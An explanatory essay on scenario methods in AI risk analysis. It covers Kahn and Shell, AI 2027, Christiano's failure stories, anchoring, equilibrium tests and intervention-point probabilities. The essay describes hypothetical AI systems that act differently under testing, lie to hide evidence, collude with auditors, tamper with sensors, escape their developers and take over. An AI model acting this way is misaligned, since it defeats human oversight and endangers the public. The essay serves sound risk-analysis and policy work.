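# Scenario-based methods in AI risk analysis and the risk of anchoring on one story

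## What scenarios are and how AI risk analysis came to use them

Scenario analysis is a way of studying the future by writing out one possible course of events in order, usually with dates. Military planners began using it in the 1950s and large companies around 1970. Researchers who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe now use it too. No such catastrophe has happened for them to study, so they invent one and look for points where someone could have changed the outcome.

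Here is a small invented one.

1. An AI company builds a model that writes most of the company's research code.
2. A rival announces a launch date, and the company's managers cut safety testing of the model from six weeks to one.
3. The model has a flaw: it behaves well under test and differently elsewhere. One week of testing does not bring the flaw to light.
4. The company uses the model to train and check its successor, which turns out far more capable and has the same flaw.
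5. The successor copies itself to computers outside the company and takes over power grids and payment systems, and nobody can switch it off.

A scenario is a description of one possible course of events, good or bad. This one is a failure path, a scenario in which a chain of steps, each leading to the next, ends in a catastrophe. Step 2 is an intervention point, a step at which a named actor could do something that makes the next step less likely. A regulator with the power to require six weeks of testing could act there, making the flaw less likely to go unnoticed. "People should be more careful" does not identify an intervention point, because it names neither the actor nor the act.

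A branch point is a step where the story could plausibly go more than one way. Step 3 is a branch point because the successor might not inherit the flaw. Whether it does depends on how the training happens to go, so a branch point doesn't have to involve anyone making a choice.

A threat model is an account of what could cause a catastrophe and how, usually in less detail than a scenario. The threat model for the path above could be a single sentence: competition leads a company to release a badly tested model, and that model passes its flaw to a stronger one. Hundreds of failure paths would match that description.

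### Four uses of a scenario

People write scenarios for at least four purposes, and a criticism that is fair to one can miss another entirely.

Some scenarios are best guesses. The best-known example in AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an account, with dates, of how AI might develop over the following few years. *AI 2027* gives its goal as "predictive accuracy" and also describes itself as one of many possible futures. Events can show this kind of scenario to be wrong, and readers can fairly hold its writers accountable if they do.

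Planners also write sets of deliberately different futures and ask whether a policy would work in all of them. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five, meant to help officials test their assumptions. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also wrote five and placed them on two axes: how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. In one of them, "The Plateau", a shortage of data holds progress back. A scenario in such a set can be useful for testing a policy even if it never happens.

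A third purpose is to show that a danger is possible at all. LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI safety researchers often publish, has a collection called *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, whose narratives make an abstract risk tangible. Such a story is useful for readers who cannot see how software could hurt anyone. Because each step only has to be possible, the story can be improbable and still serve this purpose, but it does not support any particular numerical estimate of the risk.

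Finally, a scenario can show a recommended policy being carried out. In *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, governments agree to delay the most powerful AI systems. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, recommends that governments adopt the plan and predicts only what would happen if they did. The objection that Washington and Beijing will never agree therefore doesn't refute the prediction, but it still matters because the AI Futures Project called the plan plausible enough to aim for when announcing it.

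The two endings of AI 2027 serve different purposes. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They added the second because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. It would therefore be a mistake to read both endings as equally the writers' best guess.

### From nuclear war to oil to AI

Herman Kahn began using scenarios for planning in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), Kahn wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and used them to convince the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to quite different outcomes. He insisted that the paths were hypothetical and attached no probabilities to them.

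*The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn went on to found, gives reasons for using scenarios that AI writers later repeated almost point for point. A scenario forces analysts to deal with details they could avoid in abstract discussion. It can also give them a feeling for "the branching points dependent upon critical choices", and it supplies artificial case histories where real ones are scarce.

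The same text notes in a parenthesis that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they leave out. It also values plausibility only up to a point, since history often takes turns that observers would have found implausible beforehand. Editing a scenario until it looks realistic removes nonsense, but it may also remove such surprises.

Pierre Wack at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell and Ian Wilson at General Electric brought the method into business and changed it. Kahn's scenarios were sequences of events, but according to Millett, Wack and Wilson described alternative end states and cared much less about the steps that led there. Wilson's team wrote four futures for the American consumer market and gave them probabilities. Wack's team wrote two for international oil and refused to assign probabilities, because Wack thought numbers would make the stories look like forecasts.

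Shell completed its first formal round of scenarios in November 1971, according to the Harvard Business Review (2013). In one of its 1973 scenarios, a late response to an energy shortage sent oil prices spiralling upward while producer governments nationalised the industry. That October, war broke out in the Middle East and Arab producers imposed an embargo. Forty years later, Shell (2013) wrote that its decision makers "were mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". The episode made the method's reputation, but this account of Shell's foresight is the company's own, and there is no way to test how Shell would have fared without scenarios.

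Writers on AI mostly returned to Kahn's form, the chain of events. *What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is an influential early example that tells two stories. In one, companies, police forces and legislatures rely more and more on AI systems that are good at hitting measurable targets. Reported crime falls, though actual crime may not, and people gradually lose the ability to steer their own society. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so serves that aim. Then a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, after which humans cannot regain control. Christiano gave no dates, and near the end he wrote, "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely."

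The lack of detail had drawbacks. In the comments under Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that a journalist at Vox seemed to think the stories involved no military takeover by AI systems. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, liked the stories but wanted more detail because they had no dates, no durations and hardly any numbers.

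He had a chance to do something about it in June 2021. AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, held a two-day online workshop, which Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, announced with a simple plan. Participants would write plausible future histories, criticise the implausible parts of each other's, and amend. ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" was one of the sample criticisms.)

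According to AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), the organisers wanted to check that abstract views about AI, including reassuring ones, had at least one believable concrete version. They also hoped that collecting enough stories would reduce bias in thinking about the future, though they had no systematic way to choose an unbiased set. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview by the journalist Jasmine Sun, Daniel Kokotajlo recalled that some participants wrote dated timelines while others wrote short fiction about a character's day in 2035.

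Kokotajlo's own contribution grew into *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year history of the period from 2022 to 2026. He objected that most stories are written backwards from an ending the author has already chosen, and he tried to work forwards from the present. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his account. He told jasmi.news that it took him roughly two months of half-time work. AI 2027, which appeared on 3 April 2025, took five people more than half a year.

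These two scenarios break with the older tradition by making a forecast, which Kahn and Wack both refused to do. Kokotajlo kept Kahn's format, a chain of events, but offered it as his best guess about the future. This makes the story far easier to check afterwards, but until then readers are also much more likely to mistake it for a certain prediction.

AI 2027, as the AI Futures Project summarises it, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 AI agents are useful but unreliable, and in 2026 China concentrates its AI chips at one enormous site to catch up. In 2027 OpenBrain automates first its coding and then its research. In the scenario, this leads within the year to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. China steals the company's model. Meanwhile alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, fails, and OpenBrain's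 AI begins to plot for power over humans. Researchers discover that it has been lying about research that could expose it, and the news leaks. OpenBrain and senior defence officials must decide whether to go on or fall back on a weaker model, with China only months behind. In the "race" ending they go on. The government deploys the AI throughout the military, robots multiply, and the AI kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending the United States combines its leading projects, brings in outside researchers and adopts a design whose reasoning people can monitor. The result is a superintelligence aligned to a small committee of company leaders and officials, who happen to use their power in a way that is largely good for the world.

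OpenBrain's decision whether to slow down is both a branch point and an intervention point, and the people making it stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. The gentler ending is not a model to follow either, because it leaves the fate of humanity with a committee, and Kokotajlo and colleagues state that AI 2027 is not a recommendation.

Their recommendation came fifteen months later, in AI 2040: Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on 9 July 2026. The years in the two titles mean different things. In 2025 the writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can), although their median estimates were somewhat later. In the AI Futures Project's new scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 if governments follow the plan and in 2030 if they don't act.

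### Anchoring and the errors people confuse with it

In laboratory studies of anchoring, an experimenter shows people a number, sometimes a plainly arbitrary one, and then asks them to estimate some quantity. Their estimates stay too close to the number they saw. Someone has anchored in this narrow sense if they see the title AI 2027 and guess that general AI will arrive in 2029, but would have guessed 2036 after seeing a different title.

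In the wider sense, anchoring means that a person's judgement stays too close to one account of the future, whether or not any number is involved. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, raised this worry in a 2019 comment to Christiano. Dai wrote that readers of a vivid story may conclude that "this is the main or only thing they have to worry about" unless the author strongly emphasises that the story covers one risk among many. For example, a regulator who had fixed on the five-step path at the start of this section might write excellent rules on testing but none on the theft of models, because that path doesn't include theft.

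Offering several scenarios does not always prevent this. Millett, who drew on more than a hundred scenario projects, observed that planning teams and executives drift towards the scenario they find most interesting, even though they are supposed to treat all of them equally. His evidence is consulting experience, not an experiment. Kokotajlo was more optimistic about his own readers. He told jasmi.news that some took AI 2027 as a statement of what will happen, but most seemed not to.

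Evidence for one sense of anchoring does not automatically apply to the other. An arbitrary number can raise a person's estimate without narrowing the range of dangers they consider, and a story can narrow that range without changing any of their numerical estimates.

Both senses also differ from three related ideas. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed combination of events ("a company cuts its testing and a flawed model escapes") more probable than one of its parts ("a flawed model escapes"). The simulation heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge an event more likely because they can easily imagine it. It can make one risk seem more likely without making people neglect the others. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a forecast that comes true because people act on it, as could happen if AI companies read a forecast of a race with China and sped up to win it.

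## How a failure path is written

Kokotajlo and colleagues began AI 2027 without an ending in mind. They wrote an account of the world up to mid-2025, asked what would follow, wrote the next period, and continued until the story ended. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They have described this procedure in several places and have been fairly open about where they were guessing, so AI 2027 is a good case for studying how people write a failure path and what can go wrong in the process.

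### One period at a time

The writer first has to specify what AI systems can currently do, who builds them, and how far apart the competitors are. Some of these starting conditions come from extending trends. In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains its model Agent-1 with two hundred times the computation that the real GPT-4 required. Others are assumptions. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it, which matters because a company with a lead of several years could stop and fix a flawed model without falling behind.

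Next the writer describes one period and treats it as settled. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, began with a history of 2022. He then assumed it had all happened and wrote 2023, and so on. Each year only has to be plausible given the years before it. But a bad guess stays in the story, and everything later builds on it. Kokotajlo wrote that at numerous points he found a development implausible but couldn't think of a better one and needed to move on.

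Before continuing, the writer also has to check that the new period doesn't contradict anything else in the story. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the group's work on the scenario that followed AI 2027. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either country had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. Then they noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology needed did not exist, so they added an earlier crash programme to develop it.

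Adding the missing technology makes sense in a scenario that recommends a policy, because it shows governments what they should start on now. The AI Futures Project reports that doing so changed its own policy priorities. Adding it would be suspect in a forecast. Forecasters who find that a treaty needs technology nobody has built should usually conclude that the treaty is less likely. If they add the technology to keep the treaty in the story, they are writing backwards from a chosen event, which Kokotajlo was trying to avoid.

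Scrapping the draft and starting again carries a milder version of this risk. The writers can use what they learned from the first draft, but they also know how it ended, and that probably affects what they find plausible in the second.

A writer who really works forwards also can't be sure of arriving at a catastrophe. Kokotajlo's 2021 story was heading for one. AI systems took over in his unfinished draft for 2027, but he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write, so he published the years up to 2026 and never completed the rest. He later suspected that many readers who thought such AI was more than twenty years away had found the published part about right, without noticing where it was going. He took this to mean that they hadn't thought through what they were agreeing to. Their agreement fits equally well with another explanation, that a series of small steps, each easy to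 accept, led them past a point where they should have objected.

### Is the world in equilibrium?

Within each period, the writer asks what every actor would do next. The AI Futures Project tests this by asking, "Is the world in equilibrium?" The world is in equilibrium if every actor has done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others have done. If it isn't, some actor has an opportunity it hasn't taken, and the writer must either have the actor take it or explain why it doesn't.

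The five-step path, in which an AI company cuts its safety testing because a rival has announced a launch date, fails this test. The managers' decision makes sense, since they stand to lose customers if they launch late, but the rival does nothing for the rest of the story. By step 4 the first company has a successor model far more capable than any other, and the rival is about to lose its whole business. The rival has good reason to hire away an engineer who knows about the skipped tests and report them to the government. A better version of the path would include that attempt and show why it came too late or why officials ignored it.

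International agreements often fail the test too. Someone who proposes a treaty on AI safety may forget that the countries signing it would otherwise be racing each other and are probably looking for a way out of the treaty.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that the test "really goes out the window with people like Trump". The reader cited tariffs and incoherent export controls as policies that seemed to come from ego or whim rather than national interest. The reader also argued that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television over his record on AI, the two countries' incentives would hardly change, but American policy would change massively.

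The AI Futures Project had partly anticipated this objection. In a footnote to the test, it concedes that actors may fail to act in their own interest, for instance because they don't know something or can't coordinate, and asks only that the writer state the reason. A specific reason answers the objection. An official who doesn't know about the skipped tests can't act on them, and readers can judge whether such ignorance is believable. Whim is harder to handle, because a writer who can use it freely can explain any event. The test is therefore useful for spotting actors who stand idle for no reason, but poor for predicting what an impulsive leader will do.

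Passing the test doesn't make a story the likely one either, because a situation can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two companies each choose between full and reduced testing. If both test fully, each gets a payoff of 3. If both cut their testing, each gets 1. If only one cuts, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each company does best by matching its rival, since it gets 3 rather than 2 by testing fully when the rival does, and 1 rather than 0 by cutting when the rival cuts. It is therefore stable for both to test fully and also for both to cut, so a writer could defend a story that ends either way. Which one happens depends on what each company expects the other to do, and the payoffs don't determine that.

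### Tabletop exercises and outside readers

One person imagining the moves of two governments, several companies and an AI will miss some of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore also ran tabletop exercises, role-plays in which each participant acts for one of these parties. They say about 25 of these exercises informed AI 2027. According to Kokotajlo's account on jasmi.news, the team wrote its way through 2025 and 2026, paused when it reached "the really crazy parts in 2027", played several games, and then continued writing with the games as inspiration. The team considered turning one game into the scenario but decided to write its own.

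An exercise takes four hours and involves 8 to 14 people, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. It begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The games have varied widely from that point. Most end with superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't. Cyberattacks occur every time. Taiwan is invaded in some games, and a few have escalated to a third world war.

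The AI Futures Project argues that games produce stories roughly in equilibrium because each player looks after the interests of one role. That is an advantage over a lone writer, but the players were people such as AI researchers, congressional staffers and journalists, so a journalist playing China's leadership has to rely on their own idea of China's incentives. The games also can't test anything before April 2027. They start there because the AI Futures Project considers it the last point in the scenario that is close to a robust prediction, so every group of players begins by accepting the superhuman programmer and the theft.

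People in the games started from nearly the same position and ended up in many different places. Readers cannot see much of that variety in the published text, which has one branch point and two endings. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal and security publication, that with unlimited time the team would have portrayed a whole spread of possibilities.

The writers also sent drafts to outsiders. In the largest round, at the end of December 2024, more than 100 people commented, including staff at Washington think tanks and in Congress. The team spent the next couple of months working through the comments and building the website, while the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. After publication, the team offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed the writers' minds on an important forecast.

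### What the writers discovered

Kokotajlo has given three examples of ideas that came to him or his team only because they were working through a story in detail.

The first came from a game in which some players suggested having their highly capable AI systems design a working lie detector, and the others agreed that this was probably possible. The detector changed the negotiations between the United States and China because the leaders of both countries could regularly be tested on whether they knew of anyone violating the treaty. Anyone who cheated would have to hide it from their own chain of command. At home, the president used the detector to test officials for loyalty, found that many were pretending, and set off a coup and a countercoup.

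Kokotajlo had the second idea while writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI. Once one company is clearly ahead and its AI is speeding up its own research, the companies a few months behind have a new reason to call for safety rules and transparency, because rules would slow the leader down. He applied the equilibrium test by asking what the laggards' best move was, and found one he hadn't considered. It suggests that a government wanting to regulate might find allies among companies that had opposed regulation a year earlier.

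The third concerned what chatbots would say about themselves. By the time Kokotajlo's 2021 story reached 2026, hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots, and he had to decide what they would talk about. He reasoned that some users would surely ask the chatbots about their feelings and politics. Companies would train the systems to give approved answers, users would find those answers dull, and companies would come under pressure to allow more personality. Kokotajlo told Clara Collier that he only thought to ask the question once he got to that part of the story (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*).

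All three are questions or possibilities, and they can be useful even if the story around them never happens. Nobody knows whether a reliable lie detector can be built, but arms control planners can now ask what would follow if one were. The evidence that writing in particular produces such ideas is weaker, because it consists of the writers' own recollections and the best of the three examples came from a game.

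At the workshop described in Lifland and Griffin's *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024), participants wrote a five-stage scenario running from the present to superintelligence, then reviewed and revised each other's work in groups of three. Nearly all of the 23 people who answered a survey afterwards called the workshop a good use of their time, and in general they found the writing more valuable than the discussion. But they had chosen to spend a day on scenarios, and the survey measured their satisfaction. Testing whether writing reveals more than discussion does would require a comparison with a group that only talked, for the same number of hours.

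Writing can also make an idea look worse. Kokotajlo told Collier that people sometimes try to describe a future they expect and find plot holes they can't fix. That should lower their confidence somewhat, although the holes may only reflect what they don't know about, say, power grids or Chinese politics. Becoming more confident because a story has no obvious holes is riskier, since a skilled writer can write past one without noticing. The AI Futures Project admits that someone may finish a scenario more confident than before while still confused about the parts they glossed over.

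### Christiano's deliberately skewed story

A failure path can depart from the writer's best guess. In Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021), alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these.

In the story, AI systems come to run factories, investment funds and military drones. People gradually lose the ability to understand what the systems are doing, so they judge the systems by results. This goes wrong in small ways at first. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. Each time, people respond sensibly by penalising the AI for fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors and installing more sensors. After years of this,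 the systems are extremely good at making sure that nobody ever receives a report of trouble. Eventually the easiest way to guarantee that is to take over the sensors, make them report good news forever, and stop any human who tries to interfere.

The skewed assumptions help isolate one cause. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training goal that captures what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the AI to pursue that goal rather than another one it picked up in training. Christiano assumed that inner alignment would be a surprisingly small problem, so the catastrophe has to come from the goal itself. He also made society competent and careful, so readers can't attribute the loss of control to carelessness.

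Christiano then listed ways to vary the story and said what each would change. If the AI systems had picked up a hidden goal of their own, the failure would probably come earlier, and extra sensors would do less to prevent it. If the strange period lasted thirty years instead of three, the story would be much less frightening, because people would have more time to solve the problems. He also doubted that society would be as united as the story portrayed it. He thought that in a less competent world, AI systems might be committing fraud everywhere long before the final stage.

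AI 2027 gives readers much more to check, since it has dates, numbers and a company with an identifiable decision to make. Christiano's story has no dates and is mostly about what "we" do. But readers can see from his list which assumptions the ending depends on, without having to work them out from the narrative. A writer could combine the two approaches well by producing a dated forecast and then listing the changes that would have led to a different outcome.

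### Steps without a cause

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom the AI Futures Project thanked for reviewing AI 2027, harshly criticized it in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. The story moves through five AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each far more impressive than the one before. Marcus complained that the systems appear with "no actual means" of building them. Agent-2, for example, improves every day by training on artificial data that other copies of it produce. Marcus replied that this works for mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knew how to produce reliable data on questions such as how a drone war between India and Pakistan would go.

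He also noticed that the subject changes at awkward moments. When readers might want to know how Agent-3 works, they learn that the President has seen it in a briefing. The President's reaction makes the system seem real but doesn't help explain how OpenBrain could have built it.

Marcus goes too far in saying that there is no mechanism. In the scenario, Agent-2's advance comes from artificial data, and Agent-3's from a method that lets a model carry its thoughts forward in a richer form than written notes. But the narrative gives no reason to expect these techniques to work within months. His complaint is stronger for the later systems, since Agent-4 makes "substantial algorithmic strides" that the story never describes. Nobody can describe an invention before someone makes it, so a forecaster has to argue from how quickly comparable advances have come in the past. Marcus found such an argument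 in a supplement to AI 2027, which he called thoughtful, but it concerned superhuman programming, and in his view it showed at most that this could arrive in 2027.

Kokotajlo has applied a similar standard to other people. After AI 2027 came out, his team held a contest for alternative scenarios and received about 15 entries, mostly poor. In one, everything is normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over. He said this might happen but marked it down for plausibility.

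A missing or mistaken cause does more damage in a failure path than in an ordinary forecast. In 2021, Kokotajlo expected useful AI agents to appear in 2025. He told Collier that this part was right but that his explanation was "totally wrong". He had imagined companies training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and betrayal, but they used programming, mathematics and web research instead. His forecast would still have helped someone who only wanted to know whether agents were coming, but someone who restricted research on game-playing AI to delay them would have wasted the effort.

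### Guessed politics and hidden assumptions

AI 2027 draws on trends to describe computing power, but its account of politics comes mostly from asking people. An early draft had SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, becoming law. The bill didn't become law, and the published version has essentially no meaningful regulation, which Kokotajlo described as "reading the tea leaves". The scenario also has JD Vance winning the presidency in 2028. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the team had asked its contacts in Washington, that nobody knew, and that readers shouldn't make much of it.

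Readers can't easily tell from the text which details matter to the ending. The scenario presents Vance's victory in the same way as China being two months behind, although the victory hardly affects the ending and China's lag is central to it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the problem. A story has to follow one course of events, and repeatedly interrupting it with probabilities would be awkward, so guesses and well-supported claims end up in the same confident prose.

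AI 2027 puts the information missing from its story in footnotes, expandable boxes and research supplements. The supplements cover technical questions such as computing power and how soon superhuman programmers might arrive, and FutureSearch, an outside forecasting group, supplied independent estimates for some of them. This helps with the technical claims, because a sceptic like Marcus could open a supplement and find an argument to dispute. But there was no comparable forecast for politics, as Jasmine Sun pointed out to Kokotajlo, so the extra material was thinnest where the scenario relied most on guesswork.

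The material in the footnotes and supplements also helps only people who read it. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note near the top of the page "to prevent misunderstandings" about the year in the title, which suggests that this material had not been enough.

A more direct remedy is to change one detail at a time and see whether the ending changes. In the five-step path, the normal testing period could be eight weeks instead of six and nothing else would change. But if the single week of testing happened to reveal the flaw, the catastrophe might not happen. The AI Futures Project recommends asking "what if?" questions, such as what would follow if a company's chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator. Writers could publish the answers beside the scenario, as Christiano did. One reader of AI 2040 admired its detail but thought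 the writers took for granted that political leaders would come to see AI as a race with China, and that the American government would leave the AI companies in private hands. The reader suggested a simpler remedy, which was to at least list these assumptions if the writers couldn't treat the politics at greater length.

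## How the path is searched for intervention points

A writer who has finished a failure path can go back through it and ask what would have stopped the story at each step. The search works like this:

1. List the steps in order and estimate how probable each one is, given that all the earlier ones have happened.
2. Write down what each step requires.
3. For each requirement, name someone who could remove it, the time by which they would have to act, and the cost.
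4. Insert one of these measures into the story.
5. Rewrite everything after that point, because the actors in the story will respond.

Then go back to the original path and try the next measure. For the path in which a company rushes its safety testing, the list of requirements and measures might look like this:

| Step | What it requires | Who could remove the requirement | By when | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
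| 1. A model writes most of the company's research code | Permission to automate research | A government that limits such automation | Before the company trains the model | Slower research everywhere, even where it was safe |
| 2. Managers cut testing from six weeks to one | Freedom to choose the length of testing | A regulator that requires six weeks | Before the rival announces its launch | Five weeks' delay for each model |
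| 3. The tests miss the flaw | A model that behaves differently under test | An outside laboratory that builds more realistic tests | Before the week of testing | Research funding, and outsiders seeing company secrets |
| 4. The model passes its flaw to its successor | One model both training and checking the successor | A company board that insists on a separate checker | Before training of the successor starts | Slower and more expensive development |
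| 5. The successor escapes and takes over | Connections to computers outside the company | Data centre staff who can cut those connections | Possibly within minutes | Lost business after every false alarm |

Even a rough table rules out some ideas. Legislators usually need months or years to pass a law, while the managers in step 2 can cut the testing in one meeting. A testing rule therefore works only if it is already in force when the rival makes its announcement.

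### Multiplying the steps

The probability that the whole path happens is the product of the five probabilities:

P(path) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(2 | 1) is the probability of step 2 if step 1 has happened. With made-up values of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.084, or about one in twelve. If an outside laboratory builds better tests and the chance that the flaw escapes notice falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the product halves to 0.042.

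Halving the probability of any other step would also have given 0.042, so the formula alone gives no reason to intervene at one step rather than another. The choice of step does matter if a measure lowers the probability by a fixed amount rather than a fixed share. Taking 0.1 off step 1 leaves a product of about 0.074, and taking 0.1 off step 5 leaves about 0.067, because 0.1 is a larger share of step 5's 0.5 than of step 1's 0.8.

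The product is the probability of one path, which is lower than the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a regulator requires six weeks of testing and every company obeys. Step 2 can no longer happen, so the probability of the path as written drops to zero. But a flaw can also survive six weeks of testing. If the probability of that is 0.4 and everything else stays the same, the catastrophe still happens with probability 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.08.

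To see how much the rule achieved, the analyst also has to count the cases in which the managers would have tested for six weeks without it and missed the flaw. Those cases had a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.024, so the total risk before the rule was 0.084 + 0.024 = 0.108. The rule lowers it to 0.08, a reduction of about a quarter. Someone who looked only at the original path would have thought the rule removed the risk completely.

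### Timing, cost and evasion

The product doesn't show which step to target, so the choice depends on practical considerations. An early measure has more time to work, but people bear its burden in every possible future, including the many in which nothing would have gone wrong. Staff who stand ready to disconnect a data centre would need to act only if the first four steps had happened, which has a probability of 0.168 with the values above. But they would be acting against an AI system far more capable than they are, possibly with only minutes to act, and somebody has to install the switch and train the staff years earlier.

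People also evade measures. If half of all companies kept their models away from the outside laboratory's better tests, the average chance of missing the flaw would be 0.45 instead of 0.3. The path would then have a probability of 0.063, and half of the benefit would be lost.

Responses that involve no cheating can do as much harm. A company whose model has just passed a demanding test will trust it more, and may let it train and check its successor with less human supervision, which makes step 4 more likely. If the probability of step 4 rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the path's probability is 0.059 instead of 0.042. If step 4 became certain, the path's probability would return to 0.084, cancelling the benefit of the better tests. An analyst who changes one number and leaves the rest of the story alone will miss these effects, so the search includes rewriting the story.

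### Scenario scrutiny

The search can also start with a policy. The AI Futures Project recommends trying to write a plausible scenario in which a proposed policy makes the world better, an exercise it calls scenario scrutiny. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he has in mind ambitious visions for handling AI more than the text of particular bills, and that many such plans fail once someone works out what carrying them out would involve.

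The group lists six weaknesses that the exercise can expose. One is that a proposal may consist of "applause lights", words that everyone approves of but that commit nobody to anything. For example, someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AI may try to write the story and discover that they have no idea who would do what.

Writing out a scenario can also expose a bad analogy between AI and earlier waves of automation. Those waves created new jobs, which can lead people to recommend retraining programmes for workers displaced by AI. In a scenario, the writer has to decide what work displaced office workers would move into, perhaps manual work, and then ask how long it will be before automated researchers solve robotics and that work is automated too.

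Goals can have consequences that nobody has thought about. Many American AI strategies aim to beat China to human-level AI, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asked, "Then what?" In Gwern's scenario, China's leadership sees the American success, declares an emergency and expects to catch up in a year. The United States could use that year to sabotage Chinese projects, bargain, or simply enjoy fast economic growth. Anyone writing the scenario has to choose among these options, because the goal of winning the race doesn't specify one.

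Proposals may also depend on optimistic assumptions, especially that some actor will ignore its own incentives, which the equilibrium test is meant to catch. They may be inconsistent too, as the group's own draft was when it had the United States and China agree to a pause before the technology for checking it existed. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the new scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready. If governments want to sign in 2029, somebody has to start paying for the equipment by 2027 or 2028, before either government has agreed to anything. Alexander had recently recommended grants to organisations building it.

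The last weakness is that a policy may miss the important part of the problem. The AI Futures Project uses legal liability as its example. In AI 2027, OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which is speeding up its research fifty-fold and may not be aligned. The group asks how liability would affect this decision, and can't write a believable next paragraph in which a liability law passed in 2026 prevents a bad outcome.

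Defenders of liability have two replies that the group considers legitimate. They may be worried about criminals misusing AI, in which case courts would still exist afterwards to make OpenBrain pay for the damage. Or they may see liability as one part of a larger package, not meant to solve the race or misalignment by itself. The group proposes a different test for such partial measures, which is to think of a scenario in which the measure matters, then ask how likely that scenario is and how far you had to depart from your usual expectations to reach it.

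The group put a liability law into the story and looked at the situation in 2027 without rewriting the year in between, which was a little hasty. It concedes that the law might have prevented some risky public releases. With fewer releases, the company might have had less money and a smaller lead. The group's main point still holds, though. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 inside the company, so no customer is harmed and nobody has grounds to sue until it may be too late.

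Scenario scrutiny resembles checking a war plan more than it resembles the Shell tradition of exploring different futures. A general who proposes landing on a beach and driving to the capital should be able to say which units go where and what happens when the enemy counterattacks. The AI Futures Project thinks AI policy plans should meet a similar standard, and says that even a one-page scenario is better than none. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, which is a drawback for busy officials. The group also warns writers against becoming too attached to one scenario and recommends policies that would work in many.

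The group acknowledges that a plausible story in which a policy succeeds isn't enough to show that the policy is good. They compare such a story to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid. The client should reject a firm that has no blueprint, but shouldn't hire one merely because it has a blueprint. A bad policy can succeed in some plausible world, and a writer who favours the policy will look for that world. Failing to find a plausible success story is stronger evidence against a policy, but it doesn't prove much if the problem is so hard that every policy would fail.

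### The plan for 2040

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is the fullest attempt so far to apply this standard to a whole strategy. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. They allow AI to advance quickly until it matches top human experts, then hold it there while the rest of the world adapts. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

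AI developers must publish their research, so that governments can see what they are doing and dozens of companies in several countries can catch up with the leaders. Both governments track the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy because so few factories can make them. They also use customer records to find existing chips, and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the writers estimate that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips.

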